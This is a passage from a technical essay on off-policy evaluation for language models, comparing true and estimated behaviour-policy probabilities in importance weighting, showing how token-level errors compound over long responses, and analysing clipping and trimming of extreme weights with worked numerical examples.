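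Suppose the groups are equally likely, with means of 1 and 2 and a variance of 1 within each. The bound is 2 × 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. Using the true weights adds (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, for a total of 4.75, so matching the precision at the bound takes more than twice as many records.

Much of this excess variance comes from the level of Y. Adding 10 to every Y leaves the bound at 2.25 but raises the variance under the true weights to 134.75. Self-normalising the true weights removes the dependence on the level and lowers the variance to 2.5. Only the estimated score removes the remaining excess of 0.25.

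### Undoing the luck of the sample

In an example with 100 records, Y is always 1 in one group of 50 and always 2 in the other, so the right answer is 1.5. By chance, Y is visible on 20 records in the first group and 30 in the second. Dividing each visible Y by the true score of 0.5 gives (20 × 1/0.5 + 30 × 2/0.5)/100 = 1.6, because the second group contributes too many records. Dividing by the observed shares, 0.4 and 0.6, gives (20 × 1/0.4 + 30 × 2/0.6)/100 = 1.5. Self-normalising with the true score would still give 1.6, since it corrects for the total number of visible records but not their split between groups.

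The estimate 0.4 is a worse guess at the coin's probability than 1/2, but it matches the proportion in this sample, which is what the weights have to correct for. Hirano and colleagues note that, given the counts in the sample, the estimator is biased with the true weights and unbiased with the estimated ones.

They also explain why knowing b doesn't make the true-weights estimator efficient. Because b is 1/2, about half the records in each group should be visible, but dividing by 1/2 doesn't use this information. An analyst can impose it through empirical likelihood, which finds the most likely weights on the records subject to a set of constraints. This gives the same result as weighting by the estimated score.

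Their *Addendum to "Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects"* (2002) gives the influence function, which is each record's contribution to the estimate's error in large samples. With m(X) for E(Y|X), it is

[T·Y/b(X) − E(Y)] − [m(X)/b(X)] · (T − b(X)).

The bracket on the left is the contribution under the true score, and the rest is the effect of estimating the score. T − b(X) is the luck of the coin on that record, and m(X)/b(X) converts the luck into an error in the estimate. Collecting terms gives

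m(X) − E(Y) + T·(Y − m(X))/b(X),

so the weight now multiplies only the part of Y that X doesn't predict. In the numerical case, the subtracted term has a variance of 2.5, exactly the gap between 4.75 and 2.25. The analyst never fits a model of Y, yet in large samples the estimate is as precise as if they had used a correct one.

The gain is smaller when the model of the score is less flexible. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a correctly specified logistic model lowers the variance only to the extent that its covariates can reproduce a weighted version of the outcome function. *Estimation of Treatment Effects based on Kernel Matching* (2025) simulates a method that matches similar records instead of weighting them. In those simulations, estimating the score cut the standard deviation from 0.062 to 0.047 in one setting and left it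 essentially unchanged in another.

### Logged responses in place of treatments

*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2018) extends the result to the value of any target policy π over a finite set of actions. For a single prompt, the efficiency bound is Σ V(r | y) · π(y)²/b(y), where b is the behaviour policy. With many prompts, the bound is the average of this sum plus the variance across prompts of the expected reward under π.

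In the three-response example, suppose each logged response now gets a yes-or-no rating, and the old rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become the probabilities of a yes. The table compares denominators for a log of 10,000 responses.

| Denominator | Estimate converges to | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Response shares in this log | 0.590 | 0.0070 |
| True b, self-normalised | 0.590 | 0.0078 |
| True b | 0.590 | 0.0135 |
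| Response shares in a separate log of 10,000 | 0.590 | 0.0177 |
| The mistaken b̂ | 1.014 | 0.0268 |

Using shares from the separate log, which has the same sampler and size, makes the estimate less precise than using the true b. The separate log's chance errors are unrelated to those of the log being weighted, so they add noise instead of cancelling it. (Cross-fitting also separates fitting from weighting, but it then swaps the parts, and here the added noise would largely cancel.) Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, often found the same ordering in sequential problems, which the next section covers.

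The gain can be worth having in practice. Narita and colleagues used 57,619 logged impressions from a Japanese advertising company whose algorithm chose among four ad designs with known probabilities. They evaluated a policy that always shows the design with the highest predicted click rate, using self-normalised estimates with both the true propensity score and fitted ones. Compared with the true score, the confidence interval was 34% shorter with a ridge logistic regression, 23% shorter with gradient boosting and 7% shorter with a random forest. Nobody ran the new policy, so the shorter intervals don't establish that the estimates were more accurate.

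Xie, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback*, reach a similar result by using maximum likelihood to estimate a known logging policy from its own log. They call the result somewhat surprising, since the estimated policy is less accurate than the true one. Their proof assumes that the family of policies they fit includes the true logging policy.

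### Do the conditions hold for preference data?

The theorem requires unconfoundedness, meaning that among records with the same covariates, the treatment is unrelated to the outcomes each treatment would produce. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and the two responses together as the treatment and the label as the outcome. They point out that unconfoundedness can easily fail when the people who judge the responses also wrote the prompts. For example, medical experts may ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do.

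Importance weighting requires a weaker condition, that the response be independent of the judge's tastes given the prompt. A model that receives only the prompt satisfies this, even when experts write the prompts. The weighted average then estimates how these users would rate π on their own questions, but not how lay users would rate answers to expert questions.

Even this weaker condition fails if something missing from the log affects both the sampler and the labels. The models behind part of Anthropic's helpfulness data changed about weekly. If the crowdworkers or their standards changed over the same weeks, pooling the weeks would mix the effects of changes in the models with those of changes in the labelling. Narita and colleagues handle changing policies by adding the batch number to the covariates, which works only if someone recorded it.

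Overlap is harder to satisfy. Hirano and colleagues assume that the propensity score stays above some positive constant. No text generator can meet this condition for every possible response, because if each response had a probability of at least 0.001, there could be at most 1,000 responses. Evaluating π requires only that π/b stay bounded, but Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* that logged text has even that much coverage. A text generator concentrates on a tiny fraction of the possible responses to each prompt, and its randomness is often local, so it rarely produces qualitatively different answers. A better estimate of b can't fix this, because the efficiency bound itself contains π²/b. In the example, response C alone accounts for 0.40 of the bound's 0.486.

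Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how overlap can fail, using a version of Anthropic's data with synthetic labels that judge each response pair on both helpfulness and harmlessness. When each training prompt came only with the objective it was written for, as in the original data, all three reward models scored below 55% on prompts combined with the other objective. Accuracy improved as they mixed prompts and objectives in training. Reweighting could not have helped without this mixing, because the data had no examples of the missing combinations to reweight.

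Comparing features of texts instead of the texts themselves can restore overlap, but only if the features capture everything that affects the reward and appear in enough combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the second requirement on UltraFeedback by varying the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs like the training data, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two features were negatively correlated. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic. They tested reward models, but importance weights on the same features would have equally few records of the rare combinations.

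Schweisthal and colleagues go further and sort responses into a small number of learned codes, then choose among codes that the behaviour policy used often enough. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also uses coarse actions, the coach's choice of tool and style, and obtains b̂ from classifiers fitted to the logs. Extreme weights were rare, with at most 0.29% of the importance weights hitting the cap of 50. But the predicted probabilities for the tool had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points, so a fitted policy can be inaccurate even when there are only a few choices.

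The theorem also requires an estimator that can converge to the true score and is fitted to the same sample it will weight. Hirano and colleagues use a logistic regression on powers of the covariates, assume a very smooth true score, and let the number of terms grow more slowly than N^(1/9), where N is the sample size. Su and colleagues allow many more terms. For a correctly specified logistic model with d covariates, they show that the estimated score keeps its advantage only if N is at least of order d². Ignoring constants, the 64,709 comparisons behind the TL;DR reward models would be enough for about 250 covariates. Their theorem doesn't cover language models, but it gives little reason to expect the same advantage when fitting billions of parameters.

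Preference data pose another difficulty when each prompt appears once, with two responses, because there are no shares to count as there were in the coin example. A model that memorised the log would give each response a probability of one half, however it was generated. The weight would then be 2π(y | x), which is close to zero for ordinary text, so the estimated value would be close to zero too. Estimating the behaviour policy therefore requires pooling information across similar prompts.

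This limits Narita and colleagues' advice that a good estimator should overfit to some extent, because it has to match this sample better than the true score does. They attribute the random forest's small gain to its resistance to overfitting, and they suggest trying several estimators to see which is most efficient. That is reasonable with four ad designs, but an analyst working with texts who picked the narrowest confidence interval could choose a model that had memorised the log, since its near-zero weights would also give a standard error near zero.

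### A reference model from elsewhere

A policy fitted to the logged responses can give the efficiency gain because its errors vary with the chance variation in that log. A reference model trained on other data has the same error factor b/b̂ in every sample, so more records reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias. In the yes-or-no example, the bias of 0.424 is as large as the standard error from using the true weights with ten records.

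When the behaviour policy estimate b̂ is fitted on data independent of the data being weighted, *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the error from using b̂ by the relative error of b̂. Collecting more of the data being weighted doesn't reduce that relative error.

Fitting a propensity model to the right log does not prevent bias if the model can't represent the true score. Su and colleagues explain that misspecification adds a bias of order Δ to the ordinary statistical error, where Δ² bounds the average KL divergence between the true score and the best available approximation. In one simulation, they left a constant out of the fitted logistic model, which changes the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. The estimates had large biases with both few and many covariates, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true value substantially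 less than 95% of the time.

Of the practices described earlier, fitting a model to both responses in each pair, as Xu and colleagues sometimes do, is closest to what Hirano and colleagues analyse, and it may get part of the gain if the fit is good. The TL;DR reference can't get the gain, because it was trained on filtered summaries. A reference fitted only to the preferred responses is estimated from the log, but it approaches the distribution of preferred responses instead of b.

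The distinction between a reference model's uses has a parallel in econometrics. To estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it, an analyst uses the propensity score twice, once to define that group and once in the denominator to correct for selection. Hirano and colleagues show that, when the true score is known, the efficient estimator uses it to define the group and uses the estimated score only in the denominator. Using the estimate in both places may be better or worse than using the true score in both. Replacing a known quantity with an estimate therefore helps only where the estimate cancels chance variation in the sample.

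The true probabilities are still useful. *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026) shows that knowing the propensity score leaves the efficiency bound unchanged but reduces exposure to misspecification. In randomised trials, where the probability is known by design, *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) uses the known probability in its main analysis and treats an estimated one as an optional refinement. A developer who can record the sampler's probabilities should do so, since using them avoids the bias that comes from estimating the behaviour policy.

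When the true score is known, Hirano and colleagues suggest making it the leading term of the fitted model. For a language model, this could mean starting from the sampler and fitting a few adjustments to the logged responses. In the three-response example, b is almost exactly b̂ sampled at temperature 1.5. Fitting only the temperature to the 10,000 logged responses moves the limit of the estimate from 1.014 to 0.589, with a standard error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0135 for the true b. Fitting the temperature alone works here because the sampler was the reference model at another temperature. No single temperature would turn one model into UltraFeedback's mixture of 17 models with hidden system prompts.

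## Estimated behaviour policies for long sequences

The examples so far treat a response as a single choice with a single probability. For a response of T tokens, the importance weight is a product of token ratios:

π(y | x) / b̂(y | x) = Π π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / b̂(yₜ | x, earlier tokens), for t = 1 to T.

An error in b̂ enters the weight once per token. Fitting b̂ to the log being weighted can still cancel chance variation in that log, as it does for propensity scores. But small errors at each token can compound into a large error in the estimated probability of the whole response.

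### Fitting the policy to the trajectories being weighted

Hanna and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent takes a series of actions, each affecting what happens later. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's return by the product of π/b over its steps. Their estimator replaces b with the policy that makes the actions in those same trajectories most likely. They also let this fitted policy depend on the previous k steps, even though the true b depended only on the current state.

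In the simplest case, only the actions are random. A single observation of a trajectory then reveals its return, and the trajectory's probability under π is the weight that return should have in the average. Seeing the same trajectory again adds no information, but ordinary importance sampling counts it again. If the fitted policy conditions on the entire history, its probability for each trajectory equals that trajectory's share of the log, so dividing by it cancels the repeats. Once the log contains every possible trajectory, the estimate is exactly the value of π. Conditioning on a shorter history removes only part of the error, because the product of the action frequencies at each step doesn't generally equal the whole trajectory's share of the log.

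One experiment used a task with five steps and two actions, only one of which earns a reward. The behaviour policy picks the rewarded action 60% of the time, and the target policy picks it 40% of the time. With k = 4, the mean squared error eventually fell to about 10⁻³¹, more than 20 orders of magnitude below the error with k = 3. Rewards in this task depend only on the actions, so once the log covers every history, the estimate is exact apart from floating-point rounding. With small and medium logs, though, only k = 0 did better than using the true behaviour policy.

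Another experiment, on a 4 × 4 grid with up to 100 steps per attempt, varied the data used to fit b̂. Fitting b̂ to the log being weighted gave a lower error than using the true policy at every sample size. Fitting it to a separate log gave a high error when data were scarce, and the error only approached that of the true policy as the logs grew. Fitting it to both logs and weighting one of them also gave a high error when data were scarce, but the error then fell faster than with the true policy. Fitting b̂ to the log being weighted helped even when π and b were identical and every true weight was therefore 1.

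The gain depended on the estimator and the task. In a 20-step task of steering a point towards a goal, the fitted policy improved ordinary importance sampling but made little difference to the self-normalised form. Hanna and colleagues also fitted neural networks to 400 trajectories from each of two simulated robots. The networks lowered the error on one robot, Hopper, but the improvement on the other wasn't statistically significant.

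The Hopper results also show that the network that best predicts held-out actions isn't always the best b̂ to use as the denominator. A smaller network had about 25% less error than that network. As fitting went on, the value estimate moved from too high to too low, because a poor b̂ gives the logged actions too little probability and an overfitted one gives them too much. Hanna and colleagues had not found a rule for stopping when the estimate crosses the true value. Developers usually compare language models by held-out likelihood, so they could choose the wrong b̂ in the same way.

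### Counting responses gives a doubly robust estimate

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the gain with an identity for single decisions. Fix one prompt, and suppose that response y appears n(y) times among n records, with average reward r̂(y). Estimate the behaviour policy by counting, so b̂(y) = n(y)/n. Importance weighting then gives

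(1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ)/b̂(yᵢ)] · rᵢ = Σ π(y) · r̂(y),

because the n(y) records of each response cancel the n(y) in its denominator. The right-hand side is the direct method, with average rewards as the outcome model. Within each group of identical responses, the deviations from the average reward add up to zero, so

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ)/b̂(yᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ)) = 0.

Adding this zero to the direct method changes nothing, but it produces the formula for a doubly robust estimator:

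Σ π(y) · r̂(y) + (1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ)/b̂(yᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ)).

So an analyst who weights by counted frequencies is already using a doubly robust estimator, whose outcome model is implicit in the counts. The identity holds only if every response that π can produce appears in the log. With several prompts, it holds if the analyst counts responses separately for each prompt.

Their numerical example has two equally likely prompts and two responses. For both prompts, the behaviour policy b picks response 1 with probability 0.3 and the target policy π picks it with probability 0.4. Response 1 earns 10.1 or 10.3 on average, depending on the prompt, and response 0 earns 0.1 or 0.3, so the true value of π is 4.2. If the rewards have no noise, n times the large-sample variance is 37.9 with the true b, 0.0105 with b estimated from overall counts, and 0.0100 with b estimated from separate counts for each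 prompt.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting for how often the high-reward response happened to appear. Separate counts for each prompt add a little more even though b does not depend on the prompt, just as separate shares for each group helped in the coin example.

### How much history to include

For trajectories, Zhou and colleagues split the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling into two parts. One is a variance of order 1/n, which falls or stays the same as b̂ conditions on a longer history. The other reflects finite-sample bias and is at most of order

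(k + 1) · C^(2T) / (n^1.5 · ε²),

multiplied by the square of the largest reward. C is an upper limit on the ratio of π to b̂ at each step, and ε is a lower limit on the probability of any action. A longer history therefore helps in large logs and can hurt in small ones. The table gives their results for several estimators.

| Estimator | What it weights | Variance with more history | Finite-sample bias with more history |
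|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The whole return, by the full product of ratios | Falls | Rises |
| Sequential | Each reward, by the product up to that step | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, wrong outcome model | The outcome model's errors, by the product up to that step | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | The same errors | No change | Rises |
| Marginalised | Each reward, by how much likelier π is than b to reach that state and action | Rises | Rises |

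When the outcome model is correct, the doubly robust estimator is already efficient, so adding history does not improve it. Adding history makes the marginalised estimator worse because its advantage comes from not depending on the path to a state, and history restores that dependence.

This was tested on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In large samples, longer histories generally reduced the error of the sequential estimator and the doubly robust estimator with a wrong outcome model, but increased the error of the marginalised estimator. Estimating b also generally gave more bias than using the true b. On three other simulated control tasks, using history improved ordinary importance sampling in large samples. These tests were favourable because the fitted model had the same form as the true behaviour policy.

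In text generation, the sequential estimator is the same as the ordinary one when the only reward comes at the end of a response. The marginalised ratio is also the product of token ratios, because the state is the whole text so far and only one sequence of tokens can produce it. So neither the sequential nor the marginalised estimator has lower variance than the ordinary one for a full response.

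A language model used as b̂ also conditions on all the preceding text, so shortening the history to limit the bias would misrepresent b. The theorem's bound is too loose to show that the bias is small. With C = 1.05 and 200 tokens, C^(2T) is about 300 million, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε can be at most 0.00002. The actual bias may be far smaller than the bound.

### Small errors multiply

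These gains don't extend to a reference model trained on other data. In the appendix of *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, the bound for a b̂ fitted to independent data grows exponentially with the number of steps. If b̂ has a relative error of at most δ at each step, then b/b̂ is at most 1/(1 − δ) at each step, and the product over T steps is at most (1 − δ)^(−T). When rewards can't be negative, the bias is therefore at most

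[(1 − δ)^(−T) − 1] · v,

where v is the true value of π.

An example in the same appendix shows that the bias can grow this fast. An agent makes T binary choices and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses 0 every time. The target policy always chooses 0, and the behaviour policy chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. When all earlier choices were 0, b̂ gives 0 a probability of (1 − δ)/2 instead of 1/2. The true value is 1, but the expected estimate is (1 − δ)^(−T).

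If b̂ makes every token ratio in a 200-token response 1% too high, the weight on the response is 1.01^200, or about 7.3, times what it should be. If every ratio is 1% too low, the weight is about 0.13 times what it should be.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the 1% errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most would cancel and the weight would typically be off by about 15%. But some common causes of error in b̂ shift the estimated probabilities of many tokens in the same direction. For example, a reference model evaluated at too low a temperature gives too little probability to unlikely tokens throughout the response.

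The appendix also reports a simulation with 15 steps and five possible moves at each step. An average absolute error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the value estimate wrong by more than 50%. The estimate is less fragile than this suggests, because 0.06 is a 30% relative error for a move with probability 0.2. But a 200-token response has more than 13 times as many steps as the simulation.

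*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) gives a related condition on the ratio between the model in training and the behaviour policy. If the logarithm of each token ratio in a response of T tokens is at most a/√T in absolute value, for a small constant a, a measure of the total mismatch stays below a² at any length. A response ten times as long then needs token ratios about three times as close to 1. Errors in b̂ that all have the same sign would have to shrink faster, in proportion to 1/T.

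Training methods often avoid the product of per-token ratios. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice of weighting each token by its own ratio, because the product has high variance on long sequences. A 1% error in b̂ then remains a 1% error in each weight. The sum of the weighted rewards is useful for computing training gradients, but it doesn't estimate the policy's value. For example, if π equals b, every ratio is 1 and the sum is the reward multiplied by the response length.

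Token ratios also leave part of the mismatch uncorrected. They correct the choice of each token given the text so far, but that earlier text still comes from the behaviour policy. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the remaining error by A · T² · κ, where T is the number of tokens, A limits how much better or worse than average an action can be under b, and κ is the largest KL divergence between π and b at each position, averaged over positions. With 200 tokens, the bound is informative only if κ is well below 1/40,000.

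### Recovering probabilities from logged text

Problems other than an unrecorded temperature can stop a developer from recovering a known model's sampling probabilities. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) met such problems in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, where they used logs from some language model agents to predict how well others would perform. The agents answered questions, ran simulated science experiments, did household chores in a text game and shopped online. To compute importance weights, the researchers ran the behaviour model again over the logged actions and read off its token probabilities.

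The rescored probabilities aren't the sampling probabilities, because the agents had used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The logged text therefore has probability 1 and every alternative has probability 0. If the model gave each chosen token a probability of 0.9, rescoring a 200-token response would yield about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, making its importance weight 1.4 billion times too large. Putting 1 in the denominator would fix that response's weight, but the log would still contain nothing about the alternatives, so overlap fails as well.

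Token boundaries cause another difficulty because logs often store text, while the model assigns probabilities to tokens. A tokenizer may merge the last characters of the prompt and the first characters of the response into one token, so no token boundary marks where the response starts. Liu and colleagues handle this by finding the longest run of tokens that the prompt shares with the combined text. Different token sequences can also spell the same text, so a log without token identifiers may not show which one the model produced.

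Software may also change the output before storing it. At one point in the household game, a model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." although the agent was already there, so the command wasn't among the 29 that the game allowed. The collection software searched for the allowed command that shared the most words with the model's output. Two commands tied with two shared words each, and the software chose the one earlier in the list, "go to cabinet 1". It logged and executed this command, which the model had never written.

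The true probability of the logged command is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the software would have turned into it. Nobody can list all those outputs, so Liu and colleagues score the text of the command itself instead. They do the same for the target policy in the numerator, but the errors may not cancel. Preference data would have the same problem if someone trimmed or reformatted the responses before storing them. Recording token identifiers and sampling probabilities at generation time solves the other problems but not this one.

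The logarithms of the resulting trajectory weights reached absolute values of 18 to 35, depending on the task, so the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Each estimator ranked several versions of an agent, usually five, that differed mainly in how often a random action replaced the agent's own. Across six comparisons, the average rank correlation with the true scores was −0.61 for importance sampling, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.48 for self-normalised weights. Liu and colleagues attribute the apparent successes of self-normalised weights to ties caused by numerical underflow.

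Their own method simulates the environment and uses no importance weights. Its average correlation was 0.82, although it predicted a score of 0.51 for one agent whose true score was 0.17. I wouldn't read much into any single correlation based on five points. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a wrong b̂, because weights this extreme would make the estimate useless even with exact probabilities.

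### Full responses and small sets of actions

A simple model separates these effects. Each token is 0 or 1, the behaviour policy generates 1 with probability 0.6, and the reward is the share of 1s in the response. The table compares three denominators for a log of 10,000 responses: the true b, a probability estimated from that log, and a probability of 0.606 fixed in advance, which is 1% too high. The standard errors come from large-sample formulas.

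| Tokens | Probability of 1 under π, also the true value | Standard error, true b | Standard error, b̂ from the same log | Expected estimate, b̂ fixed at 0.606 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.404 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.0054 | 0.0029 | 0.676 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 1.107 |

With five tokens, estimating b from the log almost halves the standard error, and the fixed mistake hardly matters. With 200 tokens and a target policy close to b, estimating b from the log helps just as much, but the fixed mistake shifts the estimate by about 20 standard errors. The shift would be larger if the errors on 0s and 1s didn't partly offset each other.

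When π is far from b, importance weighting fails with any of these denominators. A typical log of 10,000 responses would contain almost none of those that π usually generates, so the estimate would usually be close to zero. The KL divergence here is 16.2, less than the 19.0 between one of the TL;DR policies and its supervised starting point.

So compounding error matters most when π stays close to b, which is also when importance weighting of full responses could otherwise work. A model fitted to the log can avoid this error, but only if it has few free parameters. If the model is correctly specified and has d parameters, with n much larger than d, standard likelihood theory gives a typical error of about √(d/n) in the logarithm of b̂ for a response drawn from b. This error doesn't grow with the length of the response, because longer responses also supply more tokens for the fit. With 10,000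 responses, b̂ is typically off by about 1% for one parameter and by a factor of about 1.6 for 2,500. The formula doesn't cover refitting a whole language model, but it does cover the temperature adjustment in the previous section.

A behaviour policy is easier to estimate when the set of actions is small, because the log repeats each choice many times, and errors compound less when a decision has few steps. An advertising system that picks one of four designs makes a single choice, so its errors don't compound, and fitting b̂ to the log can achieve most of the predicted gain. An agent that chooses among a few tools on each turn is an intermediate case. Its errors multiply over turns instead of tokens, but a poorly fitted model of those choices can still bias the result over a long conversation.

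## What clipping the weights does to the error

Extreme weights often make importance weighting fail on long responses, and the usual remedy is to clip them at a cap τ. Clipping lowers the variance whatever made the weights large, but its effect on bias depends on the cause. If π favours a response that the behaviour policy rarely gave, the large weight is correct and clipping it introduces bias. If the weight is large because b̂ is too small, clipping it may remove part of the existing bias.

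### Bias and variance with the true weights

Suppose first that the weights use the true b. Without a cap, a response contributes π · r to the expected estimate. With a cap, it contributes min(π, τb) · r. The bias is therefore

−Σ [π(y) − τ · b(y)] · r(y), summed over the responses with π(y) > τ · b(y).

If rewards can't be negative, clipping correct weights can only lower the expected estimate. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) derives this bias and a bound on the variance. The square of a clipped weight is at most the cap τ times the original weight, so with n records the variance is at most τ · E[r²]/n, where the expectation is over responses from π. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that an infinite cap gives no bias but possibly infinite variance, while a cap of zero makes the estimate always zero.

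In the three-response example with yes-or-no ratings, response C has a true weight of 5. A cap of 3 lowers the limit of the estimate from 0.59 to 0.43 and cuts the variance per record from 1.82 to 0.70. Whether this is a good trade depends on the size of the log. The table gives the cap with the lowest root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance.

| Records | Best cap | Error with that cap | Error without a cap |
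|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.302 | 0.426 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | 4.99 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 |

More records reduce the variance but leave the bias of a fixed cap unchanged, so the cap τ should rise with the sample size n. Ionides derives the rate for weights whose density falls like z^−(α+2) at large values z, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With bounded rewards, the bias shrinks like τ^−α. When α is below 1, the unclipped variance is infinite and the clipped variance grows like τ^(1−α)/n. Balancing the squared bias against this variance gives a cap proportional to n^(1/(1+α)).

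Heavier tails therefore call for a higher cap, which is surprising, since heavy tails are the reason for clipping. When the tail is heavier, more of the true value lies in it, so clipping it adds more bias.

Analysts seldom know α, and Ionides recommends a cap of √n as a general choice. This cap makes the estimate converge under weak conditions and keeps the usual rate of convergence when the unclipped estimate has finite variance. In a simulation with normal distributions, a cap of n^0.25 gave poor results in large samples because bias dominated the error, while n^0.75 removed too little variance. The analyst can also estimate the squared bias and the variance for each possible cap from the records, and choose the cap with the smallest sum.

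Clipping the weights doesn't make up for a lack of overlap between the target policy and b. In the previous section's model of 200-token responses, one target policy was so far from b that importance weighting failed with any denominator. With 10,000 responses and a cap of √n = 100, the expected estimate for that policy is below 0.02, but the true value is 0.40. The standard error is below 0.01, so the estimate would look precise. Ionides warns that clipping is "not a panacea" for a very poor sampling distribution, and that its bias is hardest to estimate where it matters most. The bias depends on responses with large weights, and the log contains few of them.

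### Trimming in econometrics

Econometricians usually trim the data instead of clipping the weights. They drop every record whose propensity score is below a threshold, whereas clipping keeps part of such a record's contribution.

For some quantities, no clipping threshold gives a good estimate. *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* (Khan and Tamer, 2010) studies cases where the data determine the answer only because the weights can be arbitrarily large. Unlimited data would reveal the quantity, but no estimator's error falls at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n.

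Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, calculate what trimming costs. Take the earlier missing-data problem, in which the analyst sees an outcome with probability b(X), and drop the records with b(X) below a threshold t. The bias is approximately −m · P[b(X) ≤ t], where m is the average outcome when the propensity score is close to zero. The mean squared error is lowest when

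t · P[b(X) ≤ t] = s / (2n · m²),

where s is the average squared outcome in the same region. If propensity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome is always 1, the best threshold is 1/√(2n). For 10,000 records this is about 0.007, so the largest remaining weight is about 141, against 100 under the √n rule. In the heavy-tailed case the formulas for clipping and trimming also give the same rate, with the largest weight growing like n^(1/(1+α)).

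The threshold that minimises mean squared error makes the bias about as large as the standard error, so an ordinary confidence interval around the trimmed estimate stays off centre however much data the analyst collects. Ma and Wang estimate this bias and correct for it. They regress the outcome on the propensity score among the records with low scores, then use the regression to predict the average contribution of the records they dropped. They build the confidence interval by repeating the whole procedure on subsamples.

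The correction doesn't work with a fixed threshold, and it becomes unreliable if many records have propensity scores at or very near zero, because the regression must then extrapolate. This happens with text when the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, since many responses that π could give then have zero probability under b.

A fixed threshold also changes which effect is estimated. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) does this deliberately, reporting a treatment's effect for the part of the population in which the data allow the most precise estimate. Suppose a sample has 500 men, half of them treated, and 500 women, of whom 1% are treated. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, dropping the women cuts the variance of the estimate by 85%, from 0.0525 to 0.008 times the variance of a single outcome, but the estimate is then of the effect on men only.

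Crump and colleagues find that keeping only records with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is close to the best choice for a wide range of populations. On a well-known job-training dataset, their method drops 2,363 of 2,675 records and reduces the variance by a factor of 160,000. It selects records using only covariates and treatments, so the choice can't favour a particular result. They also derive a gradual version that weights each person by the propensity score times one minus the score. *PSweight* (2020), which presents software for these methods, notes that the gradual version needs no threshold. This matters because trimmed estimates are often highly sensitive to the threshold, according to *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022).

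Trimming people by their propensity scores doesn't carry over directly to text. With J possible treatments, the rule in *PSweight* keeps a person only if every treatment has a probability of at least δ, and δ must be below 1/J. If each possible response is a treatment, J is so large that any practical δ would exclude every prompt. Offline alignment therefore clips the ratio π/b for each response, which changes the policy under evaluation instead of the population. If the analyst also self-normalises, the estimate converges to the value of a policy with probabilities proportional to min(π, τb). In the example, a cap of τ = 3 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 and a value of 0.54. This policy is closer to b than π is, and an analyst who knows b can specify and report it.

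### A cap on the wrong weights

With an estimated denominator, the expected value of the clipped estimate is

Σ b(y) · min(π(y)/b̂(y), τ) · r(y).

The first b̂ in the example was (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), which gave C a weight of 10 and an estimate of 1.014. A cap of 5 lowers the estimate to 0.614, close to the true value of 0.59, because the cap happens to equal C's true weight. Each unit added to the cap raises the estimate by 0.08, so a cap of 3 would give 0.454 and a cap of 8 would give 0.854. The right cap can't be identified from the clipped estimate alone.

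With 10,000 records, the √n rule sets the cap at 100, which is too high to clip any of the weights here, so the estimate stays at 1.014. The rule raises the cap because chance variation shrinks as the log grows, but an error in a b̂ obtained from another source doesn't shrink. A fixed cap continues to limit that error, but it also continues to add bias by clipping weights that were correct.

Now suppose that b̂ is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), which makes C look twice as common as it was. C's weight is then 2.5 instead of 5, and the estimate is 0.398. A cap of 5 changes nothing because no weight reaches it, and a cap below 2.5 would make the estimate worse. Setting a minimum weight wouldn't help either, because C has the largest of the three weights and any minimum high enough to raise it would also raise the other two.

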